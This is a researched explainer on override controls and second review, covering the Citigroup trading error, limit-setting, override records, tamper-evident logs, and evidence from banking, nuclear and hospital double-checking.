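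The monitoring desks had the information but did not act on it in time. CitiSmart generated 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each incoming stock order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The staff who normally watched these alerts were on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, six minutes before the trader entered the mistaken order. The covering desk usually looked after outside clients' orders. While the market fell, its staff rang the bank's other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause, but did not escalate the CitiSmart alerts.

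A separate risk team also watched for disorderly markets. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended for sending messages too quickly. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader could not override the hard blocks, which stopped 56% of the basket by value, or CitiSmart's suspensions, which stopped another 37%. The soft blocks stopped nothing. But this is a single incident, which regulators investigated because the soft blocks had failed. Nobody counted how often a trader read a warning and corrected a mistake, so the case cannot show how often soft blocks help. It does show that a firm should not rely on them to stop an order that could move a whole market.

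The regulators put more weight on a missing control. Since May 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. The bank had never extended it to the London desk, where it would have cancelled the entire $444 billion basket before any share was sold. A second hard block rejected any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. In London, the bank applied it to orders that went straight to exchanges, but not to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. According to the FCA, this block would also have stopped every order in the basket.

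The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together, the fines exceeded the trading loss. The FCA based its penalty on the revenue of the trading desks that had used the order system since May 2013, the month New York got its block. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA on the case.

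### How high to set a hard limit

Citigroup added the $4 billion basket block in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident. It would stop a repeat of that day's error, but smaller errors could still get through. If a trader meant to sell $58 million and typed two extra zeros, the hard block would stop the resulting $5.8 billion basket. With one extra zero, the basket would be $580 million, and the bank would still depend on the trader reading the $100 million soft warning.

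A lower hard limit would catch more mistakes but would also stop genuine trades. The client's order that morning had given the desk an exposure of about $1.075 billion, so a basket of several hundred million dollars could well be legitimate. Firms can set the hard limit just above the largest order they would normally want to send, and a soft limit lower down, where an order could be either genuine or a mistake. By that standard, Citigroup's $2 billion hard limit on each stock order was far too high, at more than 30 times the value of the whole intended basket. The bank cut it to $250 million three days after the incident.

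The procedure in Article 15(6) gives firms another option. If risk staff can verify an unusual order within minutes, a firm can set a lower hard limit and let the occasional large trade through by exception. This works only while exceptions are rare, because risk staff who verify forty orders a day are likely to start approving them by habit.

Traders already had that problem with soft blocks. In November 2020 a trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the order on. The warning was correct, because a software change had wrongly applied a client rule to the bank's own trades. The bank suffered a minor loss. The trader said such pop-ups often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Eighteen months later, the desk still used a pop-up of the same design.

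Citigroup also lacked figures that might have revealed the habit. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders in its European share-trading business were overriding soft blocks appropriately. They named the order system that the trader used in May 2022. ESMA now expects firms to collect statistics on how often each control triggers and to use them when they review the limits.

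### Loosening a limit as an unrecorded override

One of the controls in CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when the desk that ran the control raised it to 15% because the start of the COVID pandemic had made prices jump. The change was defensible because a 5% threshold would have suspended many sound orders in such a market, and Article 15(4) requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change. But nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years, until after the incident in May 2022.

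On that day the control suspended only eight stock orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. The PRA thought the reduction would have been significant, but neither regulator gave a figure. The lack of a basket block mattered more, because such a block would have prevented the sales altogether.

Raising this threshold, like raising the example company's payment limit, in effect overrode the control for everything between the old setting and the new one. When someone releases a suspended order, they have at least looked at it, and the system can record who released it and why. Orders between the two settings never trigger the control, so there is no decision about them to record. The log may record the change of setting, but not which orders went through because of it.

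Loosening a limit can even make the statistics look better. Suppose that over some period the price moves by more than 5% on 1,000 orders, 60 of them faulty, and by more than 15% on only 50 of those orders, including 30 of the faulty ones. Suppose also that the monitoring desk judges every suspended order correctly.

| | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Orders suspended | 1,000 | 50 |
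| Sound orders released by the desk | 940 | 20 |
| Faulty orders kept suspended | 60 | 30 |
| Override rate | 94% | 40% |
| Faulty orders that nobody reviews | 0 | 30 |

The desk's workload has fallen by 95%, but half of the faulty orders now go through unseen. A manager who looked only at the override rate would conclude that the control had improved.

Citigroup had other gaps of this kind. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. They did not have the required approval from a risk committee and did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most may have been harmless. Still, a limit that traders can raise themselves is not a hard block under ESMA's definition, even if the bank's policy requires approval.

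In another case, a firm disabled a control by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off some redundant checks, and a software bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders. In May the system sent more than a million orders in one stock to an exchange, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem first, because Citigroup's monitoring staff relied on notifications from the disabled control. A fall in the number of alerts can therefore mean that a control has stopped working, and the only way to find out is to test it with an order it should block.

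Article 15(6) covers none of these cases, because it applies only to orders that a control has already blocked. ESMA's briefing partly covers them. In it, ESMA asks firms to involve risk and compliance staff in any change to a hard block, review their settings periodically, and test controls after a major change in market conditions. ESMA also notes that firms must approve and record every material change to a trading system, and suggests that they consider retesting a system when they change its risk thresholds.

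FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has found similar problems with temporary increases. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that raised credit or capital limits during the day without approval or a documented justification, or did not make sure the limits were restored afterwards. FINRA had already listed the missing justifications and the failure to restore limits in *Market Access*, an earlier set of findings. It recommends, as good practice, a procedure for requesting, approving and documenting each increase, and regular reviews of any automatic control that restores the original limit.

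Automatic restoration suits this problem because a loosened limit tightens again when people forget about it. If Citigroup's 15% threshold had expired after 30 days, the desk would have had to renew it about 25 times before May 2022. The desk might have renewed it by habit for a while, as traders click through pop-ups. But the first time someone forgot, the threshold would have returned to 5%, probably causing some needless suspensions for the desk to release.

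## What should be written down when a control is overridden?

The EU's trading rules do not say what a firm must record when it lets a blocked order through, so a box marked "reason" on the override screen might satisfy them. Whether that is enough depends on what the record is for. An organisation may want it to make the person think before overriding, to let someone else check the decision later, or to help identify badly set controls.

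These aims require different records. Having to write a sentence makes a manager slow down, but thousands of written reasons can't be tallied. Menu codes are easy to count but take very little thought to choose. An auditor who wants to know whether a payment was genuine will learn more from the contract and the delivery note than from either kind of record.

### The fields of a record

A full record of the example company's €80,000 payment might look like this:

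| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €80,000 to the machine's supplier, account ending 4417, invoice 2291 | Payment system |
| Rule triggered | Limit of €50,000 per payment, version in force since 1 January | Payment system |
| What the clerk and manager saw | "Payment exceeds limit by €30,000. Supplier's account unchanged since 2023." | Payment system |
| Reason | Code: genuine purchase above limit. Text: "Machine delivered 3 March, price matches order." | Clerk |
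| Evidence | Signed contract and purchase order; warehouse's delivery record | Clerk; warehouse system |
| Who asked | Accounts clerk, 5 March, 10:12 | Payment system |
| Who agreed | Finance manager, 5 March, 10:31, after opening all three documents | Payment system |
| Expiry | One payment of exactly this amount to this account, by 17:00 on 5 March; used at 10:32 | Payment system |
| Later outcome | 7 April: machine in use, supplier confirms payment, no dispute | Internal auditor |

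The clerk writes one line and attaches two documents. The system fills in most of the rest, which saves time and stops the clerk from misdescribing the payment.

The version of the rule matters because limits change. If the company raises its limit to €100,000 in June, an auditor who reads the record in December won't know why the system stopped an €80,000 payment unless the record shows which version applied. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects banks to keep a register of current and past versions of the models they use to rate borrowers, going back at least three years.

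What the person saw is easy to leave out of the record. In the Citigroup case, a log entry reading "trader overrode soft warnings" would have made the trader look merely reckless. The regulators could explain more because they knew what the trader's screen had shown.

The outcome field is the most likely to be left empty, because nobody needs to fill it in to release the payment. Without it, the company knows how many overrides there were but not which ones were good decisions.

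### Codes and free text

Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on credit ratings, which Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* reproduces, banks should document the scale and rationale of each override and record the date and who performed and approved it. Wherever possible, they should also offer a predefined list of justifications. A bank can then count how often each one is used, though the counts are useful only if the options are meaningful.

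Doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh mostly did not record a reason when they overrode drug warnings. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million warnings that doctors overrode between June 2015 and December 2017. The software required a choice from a menu, but doctors picked "No overridden reason selected" for 38% of overrides and "Physician approved override", which only repeats what the log already shows, for another 43%. Together, these choices left 81% of overrides without a reason. Doctors typed free text in 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

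Yet two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides, spread across the types of alert, judged 79% of them appropriate. The doctors often had a good reason, but a reader of the log would have had to look in the patient's file to find it.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) tested whether the reasons prescribers gave for overriding drug warnings were true. They studied 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, where software warned prescribers about combinations of drugs likely to cause serious injury. To continue, a prescriber had to choose one of five coded reasons. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and checked the patients' records for evidence of what the prescribers had claimed or promised to do.

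| Stated reason | What the researchers looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | Enough time since the newer drug was started | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Will monitor as recommended | The relevant test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |

The figures for the two promises cover only overrides that the researchers judged appropriate. The researchers also deliberately sampled prescribers with many overrides, so other prescribers may have kept their promises more often. Still, the reason that described the past proved true much more often than the two that described the future.

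"Will monitor" was also the most common reason, at 44%. It was listed first, which may be why some prescribers chose it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, also found it to be the most common reason, at 33%, in a hospital in Medina where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Shuffling the options would show how much of its popularity is due to their order.

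A promise is more useful if the system turns it into a task. If the clerk's reason is "delivery note to follow", the payment system can give the clerk a week and then alert the auditor. The Boston software came close to this by letting prescribers order the follow-up test while overriding the alert.

A list also limits what people can say. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that prompted doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode 60% of the alerts. The menu offered four specific reasons, such as "will review chart" and "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", plus "other". In 98 free-text comments, doctors also wrote that they disagreed with the recommendation, that the patient could not tolerate the drug, or that the treatment was another doctor's responsibility. The menu had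 no code for any of these reasons, which the people maintaining the alert needed to know.

Free text has its own weakness, which is that people leave it out. The Boston prescribers chose "other" 98 times and explained it 18 times, although the form asked for details. (For 70 of the 80 without an explanation, the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes.)

The example company could use five or six codes, each leading to a different follow-up, and also ask the clerk to add one sentence. "Genuine purchase above limit" would count towards a review of the limit, while "new bank details, confirmed by phone" would prompt an auditor to check some of the calls. One code should let the clerk report that the rule is wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "clinically irrelevant" among the most common reasons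 for overriding warnings about drug interactions, so people will use such a code if they have one.

### Does having to give a reason change the decision?

Prescribers in Boston overrode 60% of the alerts despite the compulsory codes. Nobody measured how many they would have overridden without the codes, so this figure is weak evidence about whether the codes had an effect. Two randomised trials on antibiotics give better evidence because they included a comparison group of clinicians who did not have to justify themselves.

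Both trials tested "accountable justification". *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the report of the pilot, describes how it worked. When a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert displayed a summary of the guideline for that diagnosis and a box for a free-text justification. It included a notice that the text would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything. The alert did not appear for patients with certain chronic illnesses, to whom the guidelines did not apply.

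The pilot found no significant effect. According to a review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the true effect could have been a large fall or a large rise. The larger trial that followed used the same methods and found that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the intervention than without it, with a confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points.

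Besides asking for a reason, the alert reminded clinicians of the guideline, made prescribing more work than cancelling, and exposed them to their colleagues' opinion. The larger trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, says the request itself signals that prescribing an antibiotic is not recommended. The results cannot show which of these mattered most. The alert also depended on the diagnosis entered, so clinicians could avoid it by choosing a different one.

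A reason box alone may not improve decisions. Doctors using the Riyadh menu were also asked for a reason, and they entered "CCCC". The antibiotic alert was different because specific colleagues would see the answer, or see that there wasn't one. A company could copy this cheaply by printing the clerk's sentence, or "no reason given", on the payment list that department heads read each month. It is not known whether clerks would respond as the clinicians did.

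### What banks must do with the record afterwards

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation goes further than the other bank rules. It applies to banks that use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they need. These banks have a motive to rate borrowers too favourably, because a better rating generally reduces the capital they need.

The text on EUR-Lex requires banks to have rules for when staff may override the inputs or outputs of a rating, and to document each override and the staff responsible. It adds: "Institutions shall analyse the performance of the exposures whose assignments have been overridden." (An exposure is, roughly, a loan, and its assignment is the grade it received.) The analysis must include how loans performed when "a particular person" overrode the rating, and it must cover all the staff responsible. The 2024 amending regulation,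 also on EUR-Lex, changed parts of the article's first paragraph but did not change this one.

Neighbouring articles make the analysis possible. For loans to companies, banks, and governments, Article 176 requires the bank to store the date of each rating, the key data and method behind it, the person responsible, and the date and circumstances of any default. Article 173 requires an independent party that does not directly benefit from the lending to complete or approve these ratings. Article 171 requires documentation that allows outsiders to understand and replicate a rating. That is a good test for any recorded reason. A stranger could reach the manager's decision from the example company's record, but not from the word "urgent".

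The rule covers inputs because changing one is a less visible way to change the result. According to Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), judgement can enter through a model's qualitative factors, overrides of its inputs, and overrides of its outputs. A credit officer who thinks a rating is too low can replace it openly or change an input until the model produces the grade the officer wants. In the second case, the final rating matches the model's output, so the bank can detect the change only if it has kept the original input.

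People are hard to judge by the outcomes of their overrides, because one bad outcome may be bad luck. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, considers a borrower who defaults within a year after an expert raises their poor rating. Only a significant number of such cases would show a bias.

A bank may need many cases to tell whether an officer's overrides are sound. Suppose an officer moves 40 companies from a grade in which 6% default each year to one in which 2% do. Even if the officer is right about all of them, there is a 55% chance that at least one will default within a year. If the bank investigates after three defaults, it has about a 5% chance of investigating when the officer was right, but only a 43% chance of investigating when the model's grades were right. With 200 companies and a threshold of eight defaults, the chance of a false alarm is still about 5%, but the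 chance of detecting a mistaken officer rises to 92%. These figures assume that defaults are independent, which they are not in a recession.

Few officers will override 200 ratings in a year, so a bank has to combine several years or look at groups of officers. Tasche also suggests testing all overrides together by checking whether the final ratings separate borrowers who default from those who do not at least as well as the model's original ratings did. If they don't, the overrides are making the ratings less useful, whatever reasons people gave.

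The example company can find out sooner, because a fraudulent or duplicate payment usually comes to light within months. Each quarter, it could count how many of the payments each manager released led to a dispute, a refund or a loss. Neither the bank nor the company learns much about the cases it turned down, because a lender can't see whether a loan it refused would have been repaid.

### A log that its subjects cannot edit

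All of this assumes that nobody has altered the record. If a manager releases a fraudulent payment in March and the fraud is discovered in May, the manager will be tempted to change the recorded reason from "urgent" to "confirmed with supplier by phone". An append-only log, like the one Clark and Wilson proposed, prevents this. A manager who did phone the supplier can still add a note, but it will be dated May.

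One way to make tampering visible is to store in each log entry a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. However, a person who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards, and the altered log will look intact. The company therefore has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone that person cannot influence, such as the external auditor. The auditor can detect a rewrite without reading the entries, because the log's fingerprint will no longer match the one the auditor received.

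That protects existing entries, but the manager might also prevent an entry from being made. To stop this, the payment system can write the entry first and release the money only after the log has confirmed it. Nobody can then override anything while the log is down, so the company needs a fallback for urgent payments, such as a paper procedure. Numbering the entries also makes a missing one obvious.

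By the same reasoning, the payment team should not administer the log, because its members could then switch off the recording of their own actions. For rating data, the ECB's guide similarly calls for banks to keep an audit trail for critical systems, make manual interventions traceable, and sufficiently separate the staff who manage data quality from those who handle the data. An AI agent that asks for an override should likewise supply only its reason, while separate software records what it did.

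An append-only log preserves false entries as reliably as true ones, so the record above includes the warehouse's own delivery record as well as the clerk's sentence.

### How to read an override rate

Suppose the company's payment limit blocks 200 payments in a month and managers release 190 of them. The override rate is 95%. Either the limit is badly set and stops mostly good payments, or the managers click "release" without looking. The rate is the same in both cases:

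| | Badly set limit | Reflexive clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 200 | 200 |
| Bad payments among them | 9 | 40 |
| Payments released | 190 | 190 |
| Bad payments released | 0 | 32 |
| Override rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of blocked bad payments released | 0% | 80% |

In the first case the managers are doing their job, and the company should raise the limit or add a second condition, such as the supplier being new. In the second case, raising the limit would make matters worse, because one blocked payment in five is bad and the managers catch few of them.

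The most direct way to tell the cases apart is to investigate some of the released payments. In the second case, an auditor who checks 30 of the 190 at random would expect to find about five bad ones, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 400. But a sample with no bad payments does not prove that every release was sound. If 16 of the 190 were bad, a random sample of 30 would still miss all of them about 6% of the time.

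The log also contains clues that are easier to gather. Managers who release payments within three seconds and never open the documents are not reviewing the payments, although they may recognise a regular bill such as the rent. If one manager refuses 15% of requests and another refuses none from the same mix of suppliers, at least one of them is probably misjudging requests. The company can also submit a few fake invoices, block the payments at a later step, and count how many the managers release.

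When most blocks come from one source, the rule is more likely to be at fault than the people overriding it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions from 2019 to 2021. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Half of all the alerts came from a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software also searched too wide a period for conflicting prescriptions and did not account for relevant facts about individual patients. Much of the problem therefore lay in the alerts, though a few overrides did need correcting.

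Sometimes the cause of an override lies in how the work around the control is organised, rather than in the limit or the reviewer. Some hospitals keep medicines in locked cabinets that nurses can override to open before a pharmacist has verified the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links frequent overrides to queues, poor training and confusion about what the rules allow. One suggested remedy is for doctors to enter prescriptions on time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that fired when doctors began checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part, a problem that retraining doctors to read the alert more carefully would not have fixed.

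Tasche asks whether a high override rate would be 10% or 40% of a bank's ratings, and answers that it depends on the model, because a model that is poor at separating good borrowers from bad ones needs more corrections. A limit based only on payment size is a very crude test, so managers should expect to release most of the payments it stops.

Some supervisors nevertheless want limits on overrides. CBUAE's *Input and Output Overrides*, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires institutions to limit how often and how far staff override models, and to recalibrate or replace any model that they override frequently and materially. Under the European guidelines, banks should set a maximum override rate for each model. In line with the one-way rule, they should limit overrides that make a borrower look safer, but not those that make it look riskier.

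A maximum override rate can do harm if managers treat it as a quota. If the company capped the rate at 80%, managers would have to refuse at least 40 of the 200 blocked payments. With the badly set limit, only nine of those 200 are bad, so managers would refuse at least 31 payments to honest suppliers. They might also start approving payments by phone, outside the system, to keep them out of the count. It would be safer to have the auditor check 30 released payments in any month when the rate exceeds 80%.

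## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

The example company's log records that the finance manager agreed to the €80,000 payment, but not whether the manager would have noticed an error by the clerk. A second reviewer reduces mistakes only if they catch some that the first person missed, and two people working from the same papers tend to miss the same things.

### Forms of second review

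Banks mostly use maker-checker, in which one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) releases it. The clerk and the finance manager work this way, and the sign-off that EU trading rules require for a blocked order is similar. Maker-checker stops the clerk from paying anyone alone. It is weaker against honest mistakes, because the manager starts from the clerk's entry and only has to find it plausible. In a stricter version, the manager retypes the amount and account number from the invoice without seeing the clerk's entry, and the system pays only if the two entries match.

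Under dual control, two people must act together. The US two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. NIST's control AC-3(2), which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, requires two authorised people to approve a privileged computer command before it runs. Dual control protects mainly against one person acting alone, and it may not stop a launch if both officers receive the same mistaken order.

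A colleague can also review an action afterwards. This causes no delay and lets the reviewer take time over a sample of cases, but it suits only actions that can still be reversed. Citigroup could still reverse its $81 trillion credit when a later check found it, because no money had left the bank.

### The EU rule on biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second review for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with photographs of wanted people. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

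The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones. Even then, EU or national lawmakers may waive the second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the waiver could remove much of the rule's effect.

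Whether a second reviewer catches the first one's mistake depends largely on how users interpret "separately". Two officers who read "92% match" on the same screen will probably make the same mistake. They would be more likely to catch each other's mistakes if each compared the two photographs without seeing the score or the other's verdict, although a blurred photograph could still mislead them both.

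### How much a second reviewer adds

Let m be the share of errors that each reviewer misses. If their misses are independent, both miss m² of the errors, so two reviewers who each miss 20% together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses have correlation c, the share that both miss is:

m² + c·m(1 − m)

When c is 0 the misses are independent, and when c is 1 the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors. With m = 0.2 and c = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12% of errors, three times the 4% that two independent reviewers would both miss.

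Dividing the formula by m gives m + c(1 − m), the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first missed. In the example this is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors working alone therefore catches only 40% of those a colleague has missed.

Nuclear engineers have long used an equivalent formula to estimate how much one human error raises the chance of the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out its five standard levels of dependence. Used as values of c for two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, the levels give these results:

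| Level of dependence | c | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 0.05 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The levels have no documented technical basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from data on students operating a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of tasks, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate relies on 12 to 16 students and only one or two cases in which a student failed both tasks. The estimates also concern successive actions by one operator rather than the work of two reviewers, so they are little help in choosing c for a payment check. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, holds a 1980 draft of the handbook that introduced the levels. The draft describes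 full independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual".

### Why two people miss the same errors

Reviewers' misses are correlated even if the reviewers never speak, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of all errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 12.25% of the hard ones, which averages 6.25%. This corresponds to a c of 0.14, or "moderate" dependence.

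A second reviewer can also miss an error because both reviewers rely on the same false data. In an example from the NRC draft, a customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses. The firm can do the arithmetic perfectly and still file a wrong return. Similarly, if a fraudster sends the example company a forged invoice, the clerk and the manager can both check the payment against it and find that everything matches.

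Seeing the first person's answer also makes the second person likely to agree with it. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a hospital's medication safety officer on the difference between asking a colleague to "check this morphine" and asking "what is this?" The colleague can respond to the first with a nod, but has to read the label to answer the second. Researchers call a check "primed" if one person tells the other what to expect.

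According to the NRC draft, dependence also grows when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two copies of one AI model are an extreme case of similar training. It helps if the second person uses a different method, such as adding a column of figures from the bottom up after the first person has added it from the top down. But pairing people of different rank causes problems too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Double checking medicines* described deference to authority as one reason checks fail. Two employees with the same impatient boss may also both defer to that boss.

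Finally, each reviewer may check less carefully because the other is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it increases m as well as c. If working in a pair raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 30%, and c is 0.5, the pair misses 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5% of errors, barely less than the 20% one reviewer would miss alone.

In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those with a partner who expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

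### What happens when two nurses check a medicine

The largest body of evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to verify a dose before one of them gives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study that Westbrook's team published in 2021. Observers in a Sydney children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of these doses. Nurses did a truly independent check for only 1% of the doses that required one, and for 93% they shared information as they checked.

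Where the policy required a double-check, the researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed one and 71 per 100 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. The rates are high because they counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, they found no significant association between double-checking and errors. This is good evidence about double-checking as nurses usually do it, but almost none about independent checks, because the observers saw only 36 of them among the 3,563 doses that required one.

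For medicines that did not require a double-check, however, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to do one and 37 when they did not. This difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. They were also less likely to be multitasking when they double-checked, so part of the benefit may have come from having more time.

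*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised simulation that tested whether independence helps. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. The last column of this table shows what the pairs would have caught if their misses had been unrelated and each nurse had worked as well as they did alone.

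| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Caught by independent pairs | Expected with unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Across all nurses, the second check gave about half the improvement it would have given if the nurses' misses had been unrelated (c of about 0.49 in the formula), even though they checked separately. Experienced nurses came close to the full improvement.

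Correlation cannot fully explain the results for less experienced nurses. Even with a c of 1, a pair should catch as many errors as one person, but these pairs caught fewer. The difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance, but the researchers also found signs of social loafing. The less experienced nurses detected errors at a 26% higher rate when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

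Other simulations had mixed results. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), seven of 21 pairs who double-checked noticed a planted error, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that could still have been caught at the double-check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

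The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The review found insufficient evidence to support double-checking, which does not mean that double-checking is ineffective.

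Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, report that one hospital has since stopped requiring independent double-checks in its children's intensive care unit. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors, double-checks were not associated with fewer medication incidents, shorter stays or fewer deaths than single checks over 40 months and 37,968 high-risk doses. The website also gives average times of 9.7 minutes for a double-check and 1.94 minutes for a single check. Other changes on the unit during those 40 months could have hidden a small benefit.

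*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives some support to double-checking. Units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-check did not differ significantly from those that checked all drugs, which is hard to explain if double-checking itself reduced errors. Some units may have introduced checks after having many errors, or may report errors more openly.

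Better evidence may come from a five-year research programme that began in England in January 2025. According to Halligan (2025), it includes a trial of whether hospitals can save money by cutting back on double-checking without harming more patients.

### Evidence from outside hospitals

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for evidence outside healthcare and found only nine studies. Two were in aviation, three were in chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on tasks such as proofreading. None found that two people detected errors better than one. Most were of only fair quality, and none came from banking, where approval by a second person ("maker-checker") is routine.

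In a later study by the same research group, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people tried to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This supports keeping the two checks separate, but it does not show that a second person is worth the cost.

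### The case against a second reviewer

The most obvious objection to a second reviewer is the time it takes. Halligan and colleagues cite an estimate from the Sydney study that each double-check occupied the second nurse for 6.4 minutes, which added up to 133 nurse-hours a day in one 340-bed hospital. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop making double-checks mandatory and let nurses decide when they need one, because nurses could spend that time monitoring patients.

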